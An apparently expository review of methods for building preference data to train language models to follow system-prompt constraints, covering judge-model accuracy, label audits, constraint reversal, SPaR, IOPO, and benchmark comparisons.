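*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, distinguishes conditions in the input from conditions in the model's own output. Constraint D depends on what Marco says, so it applies to every reply to his message or to none. Constraint B applies only if the reply gives a quantity, so the assistant can avoid it by not giving one.

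Huang and colleagues count a constraint as met when it doesn't apply, but they warn the judge to do this only when it is completely sure, because such cases should be very rare. That warning fits poorly with their many conditional rules. A judge that follows it literally might fail a reply for not offering a substitute when nobody has mentioned an allergy.

Giving the judge a third option, "not triggered", is safer, and the label can be converted to "met" later if the training method needs two values. The conversion is harmless for D, because both replies in a pair get the same label, but it can reward evasion on B. If one reply gives a recipe in cups and another just says "use sunflower seeds instead", the vaguer reply wins on B. A developer who keeps the third label can leave B out of that comparison.

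### How often judge models are right

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, had people label 653 constraints on replies from a small Qwen model as met, partly met or not met. Three annotators also labelled a shared tenth of the instructions, to see how well people agree with one another. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The pairs of annotators scored between 0.81 and 0.93, which is high.

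The seven judge models, some tested both with and without reasoning, matched the human labels 77% to 86% of the time. People had marked 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so labeling every constraint "met" would have scored 85%. Only three of the eleven judge configurations beat that, and one was Qwen3.5-4B, which may have benefited from being related to the model that wrote the replies. The judges caught many real failures, which the all-"met" baseline would miss, but they were clearly worse at recognizing unmet constraints than met ones.

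The judges did worst on partly met constraints, which most of them labelled "met" more often than "partly met". For example, a recipe partly meets a constraint to use grams if it lists three ingredients in grams and a fourth in cups. If a pipeline allows only two labels, its instructions should define partly met constraints as not met.

Judges also give inconsistent verdicts. When Lee and colleagues asked each judge the same question five times with some randomness, the verdict changed at least once on 3% to 35% of the constraints, depending on the model. Turning the randomness off makes the verdicts more repeatable but doesn't make them more correct.

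Canaverde and colleagues got better results. For each of 500 constraint-task pairs, they had strong models write one reply meant to follow the constraint and one meant to break it. Four judges labeled 91.5% to 94.9% of the replies correctly. They caught at least 98% of the violations but recognized only 85% to 91% of the replies meant to comply.

This is the reverse of the pattern in MCJudgeBench, probably because a model told to break a rule breaks it more obviously than one that fails while trying to follow it. The judges may also have been right to reject some of the "compliant" replies, since the researchers inspected only a subset by hand.

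Two judges can agree on nearly all items and still disagree about many of the failures. Xu and colleagues compared three strong judges on the same replies. Each pair agreed on 93% to 95% of the items that needed a judge, but about 90% of the items passed anyway, so chance alone would produce about 85% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 68.1% of the replies passed every item, while GPT-5.5 judged that only 61.2% did, so changing the judge mid-project would shift the labels noticeably.

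RubricEval shows which types of constraint cause the most errors. Pan and colleagues had four judge models assess about 20,000 constraints, kept only those on which the judges disagreed, and settled the correct answers through further rounds of judging. Because RubricEval contains only disputed constraints, a judge's accuracy on it is much lower than it would be on ordinary data.

| Type of constraint | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
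|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role or persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Staying on topic | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Layout and format | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Conditional rules | 78.0% | 84.8% | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| Length and number | 78.6% | 86.6% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| Tone | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| All types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Persona rules are hard for most of the judges, probably because people also disagree about what a persona requires. GPT-4o is much better at judging tone than at checking layout or counting, both of which a program can do instead. The choice of judge matters at least as much as the type of constraint, since gpt-oss-120b beats GPT-4o in every row.

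On the hardest cases, where the four judges still disagreed after a second look, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56%, not much better than guessing. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people more than 94% of the time on SysBench, which is consistent with this result because most constraints in an ordinary set are easy. RubricEval's reference labels are also imperfect, matching human labels 85% of the time in a sample of 160.

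Huang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, so their labels probably contain a fair number of errors. The simplest improvement is to use a stronger judge. Another is to train one, as *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes. Experts mark each criterion as met or not and justify each verdict. The judge model first learns to reproduce their assessments, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for agreeing with them. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), another test of judges in Chinese and English, reports that its scores correlate strongly with downstream performance, which suggests that improving the judge is worthwhile.

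### How the errors add up

Suppose each verdict is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent. All $n$ labels of a reply are then right with probability $p^n$. For a judge that is right 95% of the time and a reply with eight constraints,

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

so about one reply in three has at least one wrong label. With Huang and colleagues' maximum of twelve constraints, nearly half of the replies do. If the judge is right 86% of the time, only 30% of replies with eight constraints have every label right.

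If reliable code checkers handle five of the eight constraints and the judge handles the other three, the share of replies with every label correct rises from 66% to 86%.

Labeling errors are not independent in practice, because one confusing reply can cause several. When errors cluster in this way, more of the other replies have no errors. With eight labels that are each right 95% of the time, the share of replies with every label correct must lie between 60% and 95%, so the 66% expected from independent errors is near the low end. But errors that repeat across replies are worse for training than random ones. If the judge always accepts recipes that are only partly in metric units, the target model will learn that such recipes are acceptable.

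Comparing two replies makes the problem worse. If two replies follow exactly the same constraints and each label is wrong 5% of the time, their labels for any one constraint will differ by mistake 9.5% of the time. Across eight constraints, the chance of at least one false difference is $1 - 0.905^8$, or about 55%. A difference on only one constraint is therefore weak evidence that either reply is better.

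"Not met" labels deserve particular suspicion. Suppose 90 of every 100 constraints are met, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both met and unmet constraints. It will label 14 constraints "not met", of which 9.5 are unmet and 4.5 are met. Almost a third of its "not met" labels are therefore false, even though 95% of all its labels are right.

### Auditing the labels by hand

Nobody can check every label in a dataset of this size, but checking a sample can show roughly how often the labels are wrong and help find the constraints with the most errors.

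1. Draw 100 "met" and 100 "not met" labels at random from the judge model's output, and the same numbers from the checkers' output. At a minute each, the 400 labels take one person about seven hours.
2. Show two people the user's message, the reply and the constraint, but not the label. Let them choose between met, partly met, not met, not triggered and impossible to tell. Lee and colleagues' rules for annotators work well here: judge each constraint separately, don't assume missing information, and give no credit for good writing.
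3. Record how often the two people disagree, then have them settle each case by discussion.
4. Count wrong "met" labels and wrong "not met" labels separately, and weight them by how common each label is. If 4 of the 100 "met" labels and 20 of the 100 "not met" labels are wrong, and 85% of all labels are "met", the overall error rate is 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 20%, or 6.4%. A plain average would give 12%.
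5. Sort the errors by constraint type and by cause, such as a missed condition, a partly met constraint or a bug in a checker.

A hundred labels give only a rough estimate. If 20 are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

To find bad constraints, a developer can run a second judge model from a different company over all the labels and look at the constraints on which the two judges disagree most. A majority vote among more judges is not a good substitute for human checks. On Pan and colleagues' human-labelled examples, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time.

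For each suspicious constraint, two people should label ten replies independently. If they disagree on four or more, the constraint is too vague, and the developer should rewrite it once and discard it if the new version also fails. This is close to Canaverde and colleagues' requirement that judges agree in at least 70% of cases, though their judges are models. The test would wrongly reject about 1% of constraints on which people disagree 10% of the time, and would correctly reject 83% of those on which they disagree half the time.

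If the two people agree with each other but not with the label, the constraint is fine and the judge or checker needs fixing. Discarding the constraint would remove a rule that the target model could have learned. A constraint should also be discarded if it's impossible to tell from the reply whether it was met. Xu and colleagues scored only the final reply, so they removed 462 criteria that referred to particular earlier turns or to the whole conversation.

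The audit needs a fresh sample after any change to the judge's instructions or to a checker, because the developer will have tuned the change to the errors in the old sample.

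## Turning labelled replies into preference pairs

The simplest method is to choose the reply with the higher total score and reject the other. In the cooking example, Reply 1 meets four constraints and Reply 2 meets three, so Reply 1 is chosen. But Reply 1 breaks the system prompt by using a bulleted list and not ending with a question, while Reply 2 gets both right. Since DPO pushes the model toward the chosen reply on every difference, training on this pair teaches the model to stay under 120 words, use metric units and say "chef" (constraints A, B and C), but also to violate E and F.

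Over thousands of pairs, some of these wrong lessons cancel out, because other pairs happen to favour replies that follow E and F. They don't cancel when following one constraint makes a reply more likely to break another. Lists tend to be shorter than prose, for example, so the replies that keep to the word limit will often be the ones that break the ban on lists, and the pairs can repeatedly favour replies with that mistake.

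Ranking by totals also wastes data, since two replies with equal totals have no winner, however different they are. Accepting only perfect replies as chosen would avoid teaching wrong lessons, but a small model rarely writes a perfect reply when it must follow many constraints.

### Reversing the constraints that a reply broke

Huang and colleagues change the system prompt to suit the reply. A language model rewrites each constraint that the chosen reply broke as its opposite, which makes the reply perfect. For Reply 1, it has to reverse E and F:

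| Constraint in the new system prompt | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: at most 120 words | met | not met |
| B: metric units | met | not met |
| C: addresses the user as "chef" | met | not met |
| D: offers a substitute for the allergen | met | met |
| E reversed: uses a bulleted list | met | not met |
| F reversed: does not end with a question | met | not met |

Reply 2 now meets only D. The gap is still five after the reversal, but all five differences now favour Reply 1.

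The same two replies also make a second pair with the opposite preference. If the model reverses A, B and C instead, the system prompt asks for more than 120 words, no metric units and no "chef". Reply 2 then follows every instruction and becomes the chosen reply, while Reply 1 follows only D. The target model trains on the same two texts with opposite preferences, and only the system prompt accounts for the difference. Learning a general preference for Reply 1 or for lists doesn't help it with both pairs.

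Five replies to one question make ten combinations of two replies, and each combination can produce two preference pairs, so a single turn can yield up to 20 preference pairs. Two replies with identical labels produce none.

The method assumes that learning a constraint is much like learning its opposite. This is reasonable for bulleted lists, but some constraints are hard in only one direction, and reversal can't teach a skill that is missing from all the sampled replies. If an assistant must never use the letter "e", all five sampled replies will almost certainly contain it, so every pair will come with a prompt that requires the letter, and both replies will satisfy it. The target model is never trained on a reply that follows the original rule, so it learns nothing about that rule.

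Reversal can also make the system prompt contradict the assistant's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues describe rewriting the prompt but not those replies, so the assistant may have avoided lists for three turns even though the prompt now requires them. They don't report testing whether this teaches the model to follow the prompt instead of copying its past replies, as it might, or just confuses it.

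### The loss and its margin

The training loss is the DPO loss with two changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l) - \gamma g\big)\Big]$$

In reverse preference optimization (RPO), the prompt inside $h$ is the one with reversed constraints, and the loss subtracts a margin $\gamma g$, where $g$ is the gap and $\gamma$ is a small positive number. Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05.

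The cooking pair has a gap of five, so its margin is 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. Before training, the margin raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.83. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to 0.39, compared with 0.31 under ordinary DPO. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-probabilities have to move a further 2.5 apart to offset the margin, compared with 0.5 for a pair with a gap of one. Pairs that differ on many constraints therefore keep influencing the model for longer.

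The margin seems to help, but the best size is unclear. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 65.5 on SysBench without a margin, 67.1 with $\gamma$ at 0.05, and 65.1 with $\gamma$ at 0.2. For a Qwen model of similar size, 0.1 worked best. The reversed pairs help even without a margin: they gave Llama 64% of its best improvement over ordinary DPO, and Qwen 37%.

### How many usable pairs reversal adds

To measure how often ordinary sampling produces clean pairs, Huang and colleagues sampled five Llama-3.1 8B replies to each of 5,000 questions. They compared pairs made directly from these replies with pairs in which GPT-4o-mini had first refined the best reply, and with reversed pairs.

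| Share of pairs | Direct | Refined | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The totals differ | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen reply at least as good on every constraint | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| Chosen reply perfect, fewer than five constraints | 59% | 81% | 100% |
| Chosen reply perfect, five or more constraints | 23% | 28% | 100% |

Refinement helped a lot with short lists of constraints but hardly at all with long ones. The reversal column would be 100% for any model and data, as long as the labels and reversals are correct.

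Conflicting pairs also appear to be less common than the cooking example implies. If the 63% all come from the 77% with different totals, only about 14% of the direct pairs had a winner that was worse on some constraint. A larger share, 23%, were tied and so had no winner. Making those ties usable may help as much as removing the conflicts.

### Do larger gaps train better?

Huang and colleagues also trained Llama on three sets of 5,000 reversed pairs that differed in the size of the gap.

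| Gap | SysBench, constraints met | SysBench, perfect replies | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 83.2% | 69.9% | 61.3% |
| Two | 82.9% | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| One | 80.9% | 67.7% | 59.4% |

Pairs with larger gaps produced better models overall, but on SysBench a gap of two worked as well as a gap of three or more, and only a gap of one was clearly worse.

Labelling errors could explain this. Suppose a judge model with a 5% error rate labels two replies that follow the same constraints out of eight. The chance of a false difference is 55%, made up of 38% for a gap of one, 14% for a gap of two and 3% for anything larger. A developer with plenty of replies can drop the pairs with a gap of one, or keep only those where a checker decided the constraint that differs.

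Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, seem to recommend the opposite. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and usually matched or beat training on the full dataset. The two findings are compatible because their gap is the difference $\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)$, measured with another model that has already had preference training. A small gap means that this model gives the two replies similar rewards, and the gradient of the DPO loss is larger for such pairs than for ones a model already ranks correctly. The best pairs might be those whose labels differ on several constraints but whose replies still get similar rewards from a trained model.

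### How free of noise are the pairs?

The pairs are noise-free, as Huang and colleagues describe them, only if the judge's labels are correct. If the judge marks a broken constraint as met, the constraint stays in the prompt and the chosen reply breaks it. If the judge marks a met constraint as broken, reversing the constraint makes the chosen reply break it. With eight constraints and the same 5% error rate, about a third of the chosen replies would break at least one constraint if errors are independent.

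The reversals can also go wrong. Huang and colleagues had annotators examine 500 constraints from the training data alongside their reversed versions:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Perfect reversal | 85.2% |
| Slight error, still acceptable | 4.0% |
| Bad reversal | 8.4% |
| Constraint cannot be reversed | 2.4% |

"The target audience is high school girls" is one that cannot be reversed, since nobody knows what writing for everyone else would look like.

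Taking the last two rows together, 10.8% of reversals fail. A chosen reply that broke two constraints needs two reversals, and if failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.892^2$, or 20%. That chance rises to 29% with three reversals and 44% with five, so the new system prompt is less reliable when the reply originally broke more constraints.

A bad reversal can still leave a usable pair, for reasons that depend on the error. Some reversals are too narrow. The model turned "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" into a demand for a full stop, so a reply ending in a question mark breaks both constraints. It made the same kind of mistake with a constraint just like F, replacing a required closing question with a required closing statement. Reply 1 ends by telling Marco to check the seed packet, which most judges would probably accept as a statement, so this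 pair is still usable.

Other reversals are too broad. "Use at least one metaphor" became "Use a maximum of one metaphor", and a reply with exactly one metaphor satisfies both. The chosen reply had none, so it meets the new rule. The rejected reply may meet it too, in which case the real gap between the two replies is smaller than the recorded one.

In both cases, the chosen reply is still at least as good as a rejected reply that met the original constraint. The ranking on that constraint flips only if the reversal is too narrow and both replies had broken the original. For example, if an exclamation mark was required, the chosen reply ends with a question mark and the rejected reply ends with a full stop, the new rule favours the rejected reply. One such mistake is tolerable when the gap is five, but a gap of one becomes one difference in each direction.

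The instructions for reversing constraints wrongly define the opposite of "at least three" keywords as at most three, and they explicitly rule out the correct answer, "at most twice". The resulting reversals are only slightly too broad, so the error does little harm, but it is easy to fix.

A developer could catch most bad reversals by having the judge model label both replies again under the new system prompt. If the chosen reply fails a reversed constraint, or the gap has changed, there was an error. Storing one reversed version of each constraint and reusing it would also help. For 2,500 system prompts with about nine constraints each, there would be about 22,500 reversals, and people could check the ones that appear in the most pairs.

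### Reversing a safety rule

Suppose Reply 3 ignores Marco's niece's allergy and gives the classic recipe with pine nuts, but meets the other five constraints. To make the reply meet all six, the model would reverse D to "When the user mentions an allergy, do not offer a substitute". Reply 3 would then become the chosen reply, and the target model would learn to follow an instruction that could put a child in hospital.

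This is a realistic possibility. One of Huang and colleagues' example constraints requires a medical assistant to send users with heart attack symptoms to a proper medical institution. Their list of constraint types also includes refusing certain requests, such as offensive questions. Their instructions require each constraint to be replaced with its strong opposite. "Forbidden to mention Van Gogh" has to become "must mention Van Gogh", because it would be impossible to judge whether a reply followed a rule that merely permitted mentioning him. By the same logic, a rule to refuse a request becomes a rule to fulfil it.

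Huang and colleagues do not describe a step that screens out safety rules before reversal. They checked the trained models for side effects on maths, coding and a general alignment benchmark, but not on a dedicated safety test, so it is unknown whether reversed safety rules do measurable harm. The effect might be small, because the model learns the dangerous behaviour only in response to a prompt that asks for it. But developers generally want a model to resist a system prompt that forbids it to mention an ambulance.

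Ranking replies by the number of constraints they meet isn't safe either. Reply 3 meets five constraints and Reply 1 only four, so Reply 3 would also be chosen under the original system prompt. The model would then learn to ignore the allergy against its instructions, which is arguably worse.

A better approach is never to choose a reply that breaks a safety rule, though such a reply can still be the rejected one. If Reply 1 is chosen over Reply 3, the allergy rule stays in the prompt unchanged and the model learns to follow it. Deleting the rule from the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the model would still learn to prefer a recipe with pine nuts for someone who can't eat them.

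Deleting a constraint from the system prompt is a reasonable option when the constraint is harmless and has no clear opposite. When preparing data for KTO, a training method that takes single replies marked good or bad, Huang and colleagues deleted any constraints that a good reply had broken. In the cooking pair, deleting E and F would leave a gap of three instead of five.

### Repairing the reply instead

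Reversal removes conflicts between constraints, but the two replies still differ in many other ways. Reply 2 explains how to toast the seeds and when to add the cheese, and Reply 1 doesn't. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SPaR* that such irrelevant differences distract the model from the ones that matter. Their example is a request for a story that must end with a given sentence. If one sampled reply retells Little Red Riding Hood and the other Hansel and Gretel, the final sentence is only a small part of the difference between them.

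They tested this by controlling the irrelevant differences. In one task, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence. Every rejected reply lacked one of the two sentences, while the chosen reply had both and told either the same story as the rejected reply or a different one. Pairs with the same story improved the model, while pairs with different stories made it worse. In another task, the model had to write a given letter a certain number of times, in upper or lower case. When the chosen replies were in capitals and the rejected ones in lower case, the model quickly learned to write capitals but learned less about counting.

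SPaR therefore makes the chosen reply by repairing the rejected one. One copy of a model, the actor, writes replies, and a second copy, the refiner, judges and corrects them. When a reply fails, the refiner writes several corrected versions and judges each. If none passes, it writes several corrections of each failed version, and so on until one passes. The failed reply and its repaired version form the pair. For Reply 1, a good repair would keep the recipe and the quantities, turn the list into a sentence, and add a question at the end. The pair would then differ on very little besides E and F.

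The tree search expanded about 3.7 replies on average, with a limit of 15. On a test of 200 failed replies, GPT-4o accepted 79% of the results from the tree search, compared with 69.5% of those from a single attempt at correction. Leaving the repaired pairs out of training lowered scores on two tests of instruction following by 1.6 to 3.1 points.

The method's weak point is that the refiner judges its own repairs. It accepted 90.5% of them, while GPT-4o accepted 79% of the same repairs, so GPT-4o rejected at least one in eight of those the refiner accepted. The repaired pairs were also only somewhat more alike than independently sampled ones, with a text similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.85.

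Unlike reversal, repair can show the target model a reply that follows a hard constraint as originally worded, if the refiner can write one. Reversal takes fewer resources and works with any two replies whose labels differ. A pipeline could use both and reserve repair for constraints that nearly all the sampled replies break.

### Contrasting instructions as well as replies

In *IOPO*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), also from Tongyi Lab, built pairs of instructions to go with pairs of replies. They started with an instruction $x_1$ and a reply $y_1$ that follows it perfectly. A large Qwen model added, deleted or revised some constraints to produce an instruction $x_2$ that $y_1$ does not follow, then wrote a new reply $y_2$ for it. They kept only the new replies that the model graded as perfect.

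Ordinary DPO compares two replies under one instruction. IOPO (input-output preference optimization) compares the two correct matches with the two mismatches. Writing $h(y\mid x)$ for the same quantity as before, with the prompt made explicit, its loss for one group of four simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h(y_1\mid x_1) + h(y_2\mid x_2) - h(y_2\mid x_1) - h(y_1\mid x_2)\big]\Big)$$

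If training makes $y_1$ more likely by the same amount under both instructions, the change adds to one term and subtracts from another, so the loss stays the same. Training can reduce the loss only by making the choice of reply depend on the instruction. Huang and colleagues' mirror pairs have a similar effect, but each pair has its own loss, so the effects of making one reply more likely under both instructions cancel exactly only while the model has learned both pairs equally well.

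Zhang and colleagues tested whether IOPO's advantage over DPO came from its loss or only from its data. Both differed in the main comparison, where DPO used rejected replies that a model had deliberately made worse. So they also ran DPO on mirrored pairs, with $y_1$ preferred under $x_1$ and $y_2$ under $x_2$, using the same amount of text as IOPO. IOPO still did better, but it needed about twice the memory of DPO and took 34 hours to train instead of 26.

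The mirror pairs from constraint reversal already have the form IOPO needs, with two prompts and a perfect reply to each, so a developer could train on them with the IOPO loss without generating perfect replies by other means. The main drawback would be the extra memory.

### Writing constraints from finished replies

Reversal changes only the constraints that a reply broke. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, wrote all the constraints after the reply. They took good replies from existing datasets and had Llama 3 70B list constraints that each one already satisfied. The model then checked its own list and dropped any constraint the reply didn't meet. For six types of constraint, such as length, scripts measured the reply and chose a range around the result. The dataset, CRAB, has 13,500 examples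 with an average of 7.1 constraints each.

Given Reply 1, the method might produce the constraints "use a bulleted list", "stay below 100 words" and "finish with a safety tip". These are easy to get right because describing a text is easier than writing one that meets set constraints. Qi and colleagues also found that constraints can make the writing worse. They had Llama 3 70B answer 100 requests with and without their constraints, and GPT-4o more often gave top marks for fluency, coherence and similar qualities to the replies written without constraints.

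However, the constraints can only describe what is already in the replies. Few ordinary replies imitate Shakespeare, so few constraints require it, and the trained model did much worse on style than one trained on replies written to satisfy given constraints. Rules like the one about allergies would also be rare unless the original data included a user with allergies.

CRAB is data for SFT, so it has no rejected replies. To get a preference pair, a developer would have to find or write another reply that breaks some of the new constraints. Reversal makes a pair from two existing replies and keeps most of the constraints written for the assistant's role.

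### A weak reply against a weaker one

All of these methods need labels showing which constraints a reply follows. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used model size instead. They took every chosen reply from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected reply from one with 1.5 billion, assuming that the larger model usually writes better replies. GPT-4o's judgments matched this ranking 80.5% of the time.

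Tülu-3-8B-SFT is an open model that has been through SFT but not preference training. Training it on these pairs raised its average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original preference data for the same model, in which GPT-4o picked the best replies from much larger models, raised the average to 63.0. On IFEval, the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 64.0, yet its replies helped raise the trained model's score from 71.3 to 78.6. The target model can evidently learn from the difference between two replies even when it could have written a better reply than either.

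A smaller experiment makes the mechanism clearer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 6 bold headings per reply. SFT on replies with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen reply and two in the rejected one raised it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies lowered it to 1.1.

This is encouraging for a pipeline that has no strong teacher model, but it suggests a problem with constraints that involve numbers. The model learned to add more headings rather than to write exactly three. Training on a pair where a 110-word reply is preferred to a 130-word one could also teach it to write ever shorter replies. Mirror pairs reduce this risk somewhat, because their prompts ask for more than 120 words and the longer reply is preferred.

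Geng and colleagues then varied the difference in quality. They made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, always preferring the larger model's replies, and had GPT-4o score a sample of each model's replies from 1 to 5. Results improved as the difference grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen replies mattered until it roughly matched that of the model being trained, and very little after that. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's replies to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse, possibly because DPO also made the rejected replies less likely, and those were better than the trained model's own.

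### Is the chosen reply what counts?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a different team from RubricEval's (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) started with the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had a reward model score several replies to each prompt, then built datasets that varied the quality of the chosen replies separately from the gap in quality between chosen and rejected replies. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies to general requests with another model's.

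| Held constant | Changed | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | better chosen replies | 24.3 → 33.0 | 73.8 → 76.9 |
| Small gap | better chosen replies | 21.3 → 28.4 | 72.3 → 74.2 |
| Better chosen replies, first set | larger gap | 31.6 → 33.0 | 76.5 → 76.9 |
| Better chosen replies, second set | larger gap | 28.4 → 29.2 | 74.2 → 75.1 |

Better chosen replies added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2, while widening the gap between chosen and rejected replies, with the chosen replies unchanged, added about 1. On IFEval, which is closer to the purpose of a constraint pipeline, better chosen replies added only 2 to 3 points.

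The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen replies matters when they are worse than the trained model's own, and many of Pan and colleagues' weaker replies may well have been, since they came from a 2023 dataset. Geng and colleagues found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies stops mattering once it is large enough, and even the small gaps in Pan and colleagues' experiment could have been past that point. The two teams measured quality on different scales, so nobody can check this from the published numbers. But the 3-billion-parameter model's replies raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 36.1, almost the same as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got from their best replies, which is hard to explain if the quality of the chosen reply is all that matters.

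Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If the chosen and rejected replies come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected replies come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model can only be as good as the chosen replies. But $\beta$ is usually closer to 0.1, and at 0.1 the ratio is raised to the tenth power. Suppose 60% of chosen replies and 40% of rejected ones use a list, and the reference model uses one half the time. Under the formula, the trained model would use lists 99.97% of the time. Real training stops long before that, but the formula does predict overshooting, as with the bold headings, and it doesn't generally limit the model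 to the quality of the chosen replies.

In constraint reversal, the chosen reply follows its system prompt perfectly if the labels are right, but it is only as well written as the target model's usual replies, because the target model wrote it. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that this should be good enough, while Pan and colleagues' results suggest that better-written chosen replies would help further. A developer could test whether they do by sampling the chosen replies from a stronger model and reversing their broken constraints in the same way, though the two replies would then also differ in their models' styles.

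## Training on the data and measuring the gain

A developer can use the dialogues for SFT, the pairs for preference training by DPO or constraint reversal, and the constraint labels as a reward in reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the target model writes new replies, and a checker or judge model grades them.

Huang and colleagues compared SFT and preference training on four models. They also tested KTO, which trains on single replies marked good or bad. The SysBench scores below are the average of CSR, ISR and SSR. The Multi-IF scores are average accuracy over three turns, in English and Chinese only.

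| Model | Benchmark | As released | SFT | DPO | KTO | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SysBench | 52.1 | 56.4 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 67.1 |
| | Multi-IF | 66.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | SysBench | 63.9 | 61.0 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 77.8 |
| | Multi-IF | 75.6 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SysBench | 53.6 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| | Multi-IF | 63.2 | 60.0 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
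| Qwen 2.5 72B | SysBench | 66.6 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| | Multi-IF | 75.2 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 78.4 |

Reversal raised both scores for every model, by 9 to 15 points on SysBench and about 3 on Multi-IF. Ordinary DPO also helped a lot on SysBench but changed the Multi-IF score by less than a point. SysBench closely resembles the training data, since it also puts several constraints of similar types in a system prompt. Multi-IF puts them in the user's messages and checks them with programs, so the gain there, though smaller, is better evidence that the models learned something general.

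SFT lowered Multi-IF scores for all four models and SysBench scores for two of them. Huang and colleagues point out that the released models had already had a lot of instruction tuning, so more of it had little to add. This explains a small gain better than it explains a loss. The teacher, GPT-4o-mini, may partly explain the drop in the two large models, because it scores 74.1 on Multi-IF, slightly below both. But it scores far above the two small models, and they got worse too. The SFT data also included replies that broke constraints, since a reply needed to meet only 80% of them.

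Some of the difference between SFT and preference training may come from the source of the replies and the learning rate. GPT-4o-mini generated the SFT replies, while Llama 3.1 8B generated those in the preference pairs, and the preference methods used a learning rate ten times as high.

The training also did little to stop Llama from getting worse over a conversation. Between the first and third turns of Multi-IF, the 8B model lost 16.7 points as released and 16.9 after reversal. The 70B model's drop hardly changed either. The drop shrank by 4 to 5 points for the two Qwen models.

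Side effects were small. After reversal, Llama 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 87.5 to 88.1, and its coding score hardly changed. Ordinary DPO lowered its GSM8K score by 3 points. SFT lowered both Llama models' scores on AlignBench, a test of general reply quality in Chinese.

### Does reversal just produce more data?

Reversal produces more pairs from the same replies, so it could have outperformed DPO only because it had more training data. In the main comparison, reversal had about 20,000 pairs and DPO about 5,000. (Huang and colleagues swap the two sizes in their text, but the scores in their tables show which is which.) To control for the difference in size, they trained Llama 8B on equal numbers of pairs, discarding some reversed pairs and sampling more replies to make extra DPO pairs.

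| Pairs | DPO, SysBench average | Reversal, SysBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| 15,000 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| 20,000 | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Reversal scores higher at every dataset size, so the amount of data doesn't explain its advantage. The margin is less certain. It ranges from 2 to 5 points, and reversal did worse with 15,000 pairs than with 5,000, which suggests that scores vary by a point or two from run to run. More data hardly helped either method, so a developer could probably start with 5,000 pairs and spend the savings on better labels.

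### The comparison with GPT-4o

Huang and colleagues report that their 70B model surpasses GPT-4o. It leads by 1.8 points on Multi-IF, but the two models are effectively tied on SysBench, with averages of 77.8 and 77.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.2 on SysBench in the same comparison.

Matching GPT-4o was a good result for an open model in May 2025, but it would not be one now, because models have improved a lot since GPT-4o came out in May 2024. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on simulated dialogues and raised its SysBench average from 70.1 to 86.0, but the trained model still ranked only seventh of nine in a comparison with frontier proprietary models.

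### When the user withdraws a rule

The constraints in Huang and colleagues' dialogues never change. *StateWise* describes how to train a model for conversations in which the user adds, amends and withdraws constraints, as real users do.

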